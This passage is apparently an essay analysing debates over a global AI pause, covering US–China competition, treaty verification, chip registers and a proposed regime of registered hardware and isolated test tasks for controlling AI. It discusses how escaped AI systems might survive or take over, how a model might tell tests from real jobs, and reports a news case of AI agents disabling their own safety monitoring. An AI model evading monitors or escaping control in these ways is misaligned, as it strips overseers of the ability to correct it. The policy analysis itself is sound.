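In another unsigned comment in Barnett's thread, someone put the chance of a worldwide pause at "a flat zero". The commenter listed ten places able to compete and gave each a 20 percent chance of agreeing, which comes to about one in ten million if they decide independently. Somebody replied that the decisions would not be independent, because all ten would see the same evidence about whether AI can be controlled. If all ten always decided alike, the chance would be 20 percent. The commenter also argued that the more countries pause, the more the last one gains by continuing, a point that is harder to answer.

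### The United States and China in 2026

Only the United States and China are now close to the frontier of AI development. Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and Rosen wrote in April that China was closing the gap, partly by taking American technology. If only American labs halted for six months, they could lose most of their lead, as Monroe would expect.

However, the United States and China may not be racing toward the same goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that their competition is hard to call a race, because American companies are pursuing AGI and superintelligence while China concentrates on efficiency and on deploying AI widely, for example to make up for a shortage of workers. If so, China would give up less by pausing the largest training runs than Monroe's argument assumes. But its plans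 could change, particularly if superintelligence seemed close.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He calls it "complete BS" that China won't slow down if the United States does. AI companies have had reasons to encourage that belief. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration. Its message to the new president was "America Must Win the AI War." The claim could be true despite Wang's commercial interest, but officials who believe it have a reason to speed up, and Chinese officials can respond by speeding up too.

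Low trust makes it hard for the US and Chinese governments to cooperate on AI safety. Before a US–China dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argued that an agreement to slow down would require mutual self-interest rather than trust. It also noted that the labs in each country compete fiercely. Some of the pressure on an American lab comes from other American labs, and Congress could remove that pressure without China's consent.

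## Whether a pause could be enforced, and what Monroe proposed instead

Governments that agreed to a pause would each need to know whether the others were keeping it, but Monroe expects them to avoid finding out. Monroe predicts that every country would claim to comply, while the United States would never audit "its secret national labs", China would check nothing, and Israel would openly decide that it can't risk taking part.

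### Catching a country that cheats

This is a good description of a treaty without inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms agreements. SALT I limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, and both largely kept to it. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous germ weapons program. Western governments learned its true size only from scientists who defected, starting in 1989.

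Negotiators have often restricted a treaty to what they could check. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but left out underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Under the later START agreements, each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, David Manheim cited SALT, START and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that such agreements work. Monroe replied that SALT was only "the powerful tiring of paying the maintenance bills". That understates START, which came with deep cuts, but it is a fair description of SALT I, which let both sides keep adding warheads to their permitted launchers. There is a better case that the Non-Proliferation Treaty held countries back from something they wanted. North Korea, for example, joined in 1985 and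 did not test a bomb until 2006.

Monroe then offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name a very powerful technology, useful in the short term and either profitable or military, that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators that damage the ozone layer, but admitted that neither was exactly what Monroe meant. The United Nations declaration on cloning isn't binding, so CFCs are the better example, and they also show how detection can work. Scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. But manufacturers had affordable substitutes for CFCs, and the gas can be detected wherever the factory is, while a secret training run releases only heat.

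AI development is harder to monitor than missiles but easier to monitor than biological weapons. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a missile base, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and satellite images can't show which. Enforcing an AI treaty would require counting the chips and checking what they are used for.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose to stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is probably less than GPT-4 took. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip that most leading labs were buying in 2023) to a registered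 site, where inspectors could check how it was used.

An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation, while 10,000 would need about three days. Chips would be hard to find by their power use. With cooling, 10,000 H100s use about 14 megawatts, as much as 12,000 American homes, which is small enough to hide inside a steelworks. Sales records are a better guide, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and inspectors could count the chips at the factory. Even so, if the world had ten million such chips, a register that was 99.9 percent complete could be missing 10,000.

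Monroe's secret national lab would therefore have to get chips that weren't recorded, or its government would have to turn inspectors away and raise suspicion. Both are possible, and the first would be easier with chips sold before the counting began. Military sites would be the worst problem, since neither government would want the other's inspectors in them. Better training methods would also make enforcement harder, because they let a cheater do more with the same chips and researchers can develop many of them on small clusters. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods too, but that research seems much harder to police than hardware.

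In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Scher uses the nuclear precedents only to show that governments have done similar things before. He accepts that people may see more to gain from AI than from nuclear weapons and that the market for AI is much larger.

Monroe is probably right about any pause that governments had to police by themselves, including one that started next month, since nobody could set up inspections in time. His prediction is much less convincing for a treaty with inspectors, and even a treaty that some parties evade may do some good. Manheim argued that with treaties "how they fail matters", and could hardly think of one that had made things worse. A secret lab with 10,000 chips could do dangerous work, but it would be far less advanced than it would have been in an open race.

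### The chip rule of November 2026

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's access to computing power by controlling sales of advanced chips. The controls covered exports of the chips themselves, so a Chinese lab could still legally rent the same chips in a data center in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

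Washington took four years to deal with a fairly obvious loophole, despite having strong reasons to hurry. Still, chip restrictions do seem to slow AI development. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost overseas access entirely. That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still release models.

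The rule is too new for anyone to know how many companies will evade it. To obey it, the owner of a data center in Malaysia, for example, has to know who its customers really are and how much computing they use. Inspectors would need the same information during a pause. But with this rule the United States is limiting only a rival, and four years of chip controls provide little evidence about whether it would limit itself, as a pause would require.

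### Whether anyone would punish a violation

Inspections are of little use if nobody will act on them. People argued about this on LessWrong in the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023). The post itself asked whether technologies leap forward after a halt, as critics of a pause fear AI would. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs and found only one case that roughly matched, the land speed record, which stood still from 1947 until drivers started using jet engines in the 1960s.

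A commenter offered the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another example. It stopped most battleship building for over a decade, but the United States got better performance out of ships within the weight limit, Britain used a loophole, Italy lied about its ships' weight, and Japan eventually left. Someone replied that nobody would dare to cheat now, because a great power that caught another breaking such an important treaty "would very quickly launch a hot nuclear war". The copies of this exchange don't name the speakers, so it is not safe to credit any of it to Monroe.

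The commenter who had raised the naval treaty answered by comparing the consequences of each choice for the country making the threat. If it attacks a nuclear power, most of its own people are dead or dying within a day. If it doesn't attack, the cheater may need years to win, and even an AI that meant to kill everyone would take months. The country is therefore better off not attacking, and because the cheater knows this, the threat is not credible. The commenter cited an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill 360 million people, about 75 percent of their combined population.

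One person replied that leaders would survive, because they could move somewhere remote before giving the order, and that ruling a ruined country is better than being dead. The same person thought the casualty estimates were inflated, as forecasts of bombing deaths had been before the Second World War, and argued that a leader as sure as Yudkowsky that AI will kill everybody would find the choice easy.

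Both sides can be right, depending on what the leader believes. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 75 percent of the population and reliably end the danger from the rival's AI. War would make an ordinary citizen safer only if the AI had more than a 75 percent chance of killing everyone. A leader who has a 90 percent chance of surviving in a bunker, and cares only about surviving, would accept war if the AI's chance of killing everyone were above 10 percent. Few leaders are that selfish or that convinced, and even a convinced one could wait a few months and try something else first.

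Past treaty violations are evidence against the other reply, that a great power would strike at once. Another participant pointed out that the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention without starting a war. The defender of the threat said that Moscow could have called its program defensive and technically complied with the treaty. This is wrong, because the convention allows defensive research but not tons of weaponized anthrax. The United States also found Russia in violation of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and responded by withholding data and inspections.

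Still, a threat that is probably a bluff can deter people. Russia's nuclear threats in 2022 did not stop Western countries from arming Ukraine, but none of them sent an army to fight there. A government thinking of cheating on an AI treaty would have to worry about even a small chance of war. But the threat is most believable when leaders are sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and leaders who were sure of that would hardly want to build it.

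The exchange also treats nuclear war and doing nothing as the only choices. Yudkowsky denied that his *Time* article, which accepted the bombing of data centers, had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also lists milder options, including espionage, cyberattacks and sabotage of nearby power plants. mr beastly, a LessWrong commenter, noticed that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do all this by default, yet dismiss a moratorium as "aspirational, but not a viable plan". mr beastly thought the default sounded like a hot war. Expecting sabotage while dismissing a moratorium is odd, because a state willing to sabotage a rival's data center without a treaty could surely do it to enforce one.

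How soon a state would have to act depends on what the cheater could do with its lead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early ASI would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can keep their launch systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If so, winning the race would not be enough to gain control of the planet, as Monroe fears it would. That would give the other side less reason to panic and a cheater somewhat less reason to cheat.

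### Monroe's plan for registered hardware

Monroe wants developers to build AGI and then ASI, but only at known sites whose power supplies and network links are on record. Governments would restrict retail sales of certain AI chips and the fast connections that let many chips work as one. Inspectors could see in real time which model was running on a cluster and who was paying for it. Monroe says this would cost the big labs "a trivial amount of money" and hardly slow them down.

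The second part of the plan limits each system's information and access. Monroe would divide a large job, such as designing an airliner, into pieces that people or other software can check. A model would get thousands of test tasks before it got a real one. It would have no memory of earlier tasks and no way to tell which task was real, so it could never sabotage one without risking being caught. Monroe also suggests that the leading labs could give away the software for this, much as the United States shared with Moscow the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead.

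Some systems would escape anyway. Monroe expects people to use reliable AI to hunt down those that cause trouble, and thinks most would survive as fugitives selling services on a gray market. Monroe argues that this situation is stable as long as people control most of the hardware and an escaped model is only slightly more efficient than theirs. With 1 percent of the world's chips, an escaped system would need to be about 99 times as efficient to match everyone else. Monroe also acknowledges assuming that great intelligence brings diminishing returns, so that a simple, reliable system fights almost as well as a brilliant one.

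Manheim rejected all of this, writing that a single hostile superintelligence, once loose, would almost certainly destroy the world and "doesn't need a hospitable environment". An unsigned reply to Monroe made a more practical objection. Restrictions work if engineers can describe everything a system must not do and have anticipated every way it could fail, but nobody can write such a description for a system meant to do any task.

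Monroe answered with the example of GPT-4, which is general but can only produce text. But most customers want AI that can act for them. In October 2026, ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. This suggests that limits like Monroe's are hard to maintain once a system has real work to do.

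Testing has a similar weakness, since it proves little about a model that can tell a test from a real job. The defending systems might also share the escaped system's faults, particularly if one company trained them all the same way. Monroe's comparison of chips assumes that every system on the registered side stays loyal.

### The same register for both plans

Monroe's plan needs nearly the same things as a pause: a list of where the chips are, inspectors who can check it, and some way of knowing what the chips are doing. If the United States won't audit its secret labs to enforce a pause, it is hard to see why it would register them under Monroe's plan. Secret labs that train powerful models without outside oversight are also among the likelier places for an AI system to escape from.

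Monroe's own numbers complicate this. In a comment to Max, Monroe supposed "just for the sake of argument" that the best possible ASI would need at least 10,000 H100s. An escaped ASI would then have almost nowhere to go, which Monroe compared to being in a prison on the Moon. A million home computers could not replace the cluster, because each chip would be idle while it waited for data to cross the internet. Monroe made the same point more firmly to Manheim, saying that governments could "just write down" where such clusters are and look there if an ASI escaped.

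Monroe can't easily hold both that 10,000 chips are simple to find and that a pause is impossible to monitor. If governments could find the chips an escaped AI would need, they could also find anyone using that many chips to break a pause. Training a model generally takes more chips than running one copy of it, so if an ASI couldn't run in a basement, nobody could train one there either. The slow connections that would stop an escaped AI would also hamper a secret training run spread over thousands of small sites.

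The best defense of Monroe is that a pause and his plan would require different things of governments. Owners of expensive chips already keep track of them, and a government that profits from AI has its own reasons to prevent theft and escapes, but not the same reasons to enforce a ban that limits its growth and military power. Most countries let international inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants, partly because they get to keep the electricity. Manheim pointed out that OPEC members restrict their oil output even though each could earn more by pumping extra. Monroe replied that they do this to maximize profit, and that pledging to produce nothing would be different.

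This is a strong argument about motives, and the American chip rule fits it well. But it changes Monroe's objection to a pause from one about detection to one about political will. It also applies only to the part of the register that each country keeps for itself. A government can benefit from knowing where its own chips are without showing the list to its rivals, and a military lab has good reasons to stay off any list that others can read. But an escape could harm every country, so each would want to see the others' records. Monroe's plan would then need some of the trust that Monroe thinks a pause could never get.

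A working register would also make a later pause easier to enforce. Manheim's first request was that governments monitor compute, and Monroe wants them to do so for a different purpose. Manheim and Monroe could have agreed on that step while disagreeing about what to do next.

Both plans look worse if powerful AI needs very little hardware. According to Monroe, Max had estimated that a single graphics card, perhaps an Nvidia 4070, could host an AI with human-level reasoning. That card went on sale in 2023 for about $600, and people buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year to play games, so no government could register them all. Monroe agreed that such efficient hardware was possible eventually, but thought it was about 30 years away even if chips kept improving at their historical rate. Monroe also stressed that human-level AI is not ASI, which might still need a huge cluster.

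Max's estimate, if correct, would be a bigger problem for Monroe's plan than for a pause. It concerns running a finished model, and training one could still take thousands of chips in one place. As long as it did, a pause could prevent anyone from creating the model. Under Monroe's plan the model would exist, and one stolen copy could spread to millions of unmonitored home computers. Monroe's condition for the plan to be stable is that people control most of the hardware that matters, and they no longer would. If training came to need as little hardware as running the model, a pause would fail too, though it might have gained some time first.
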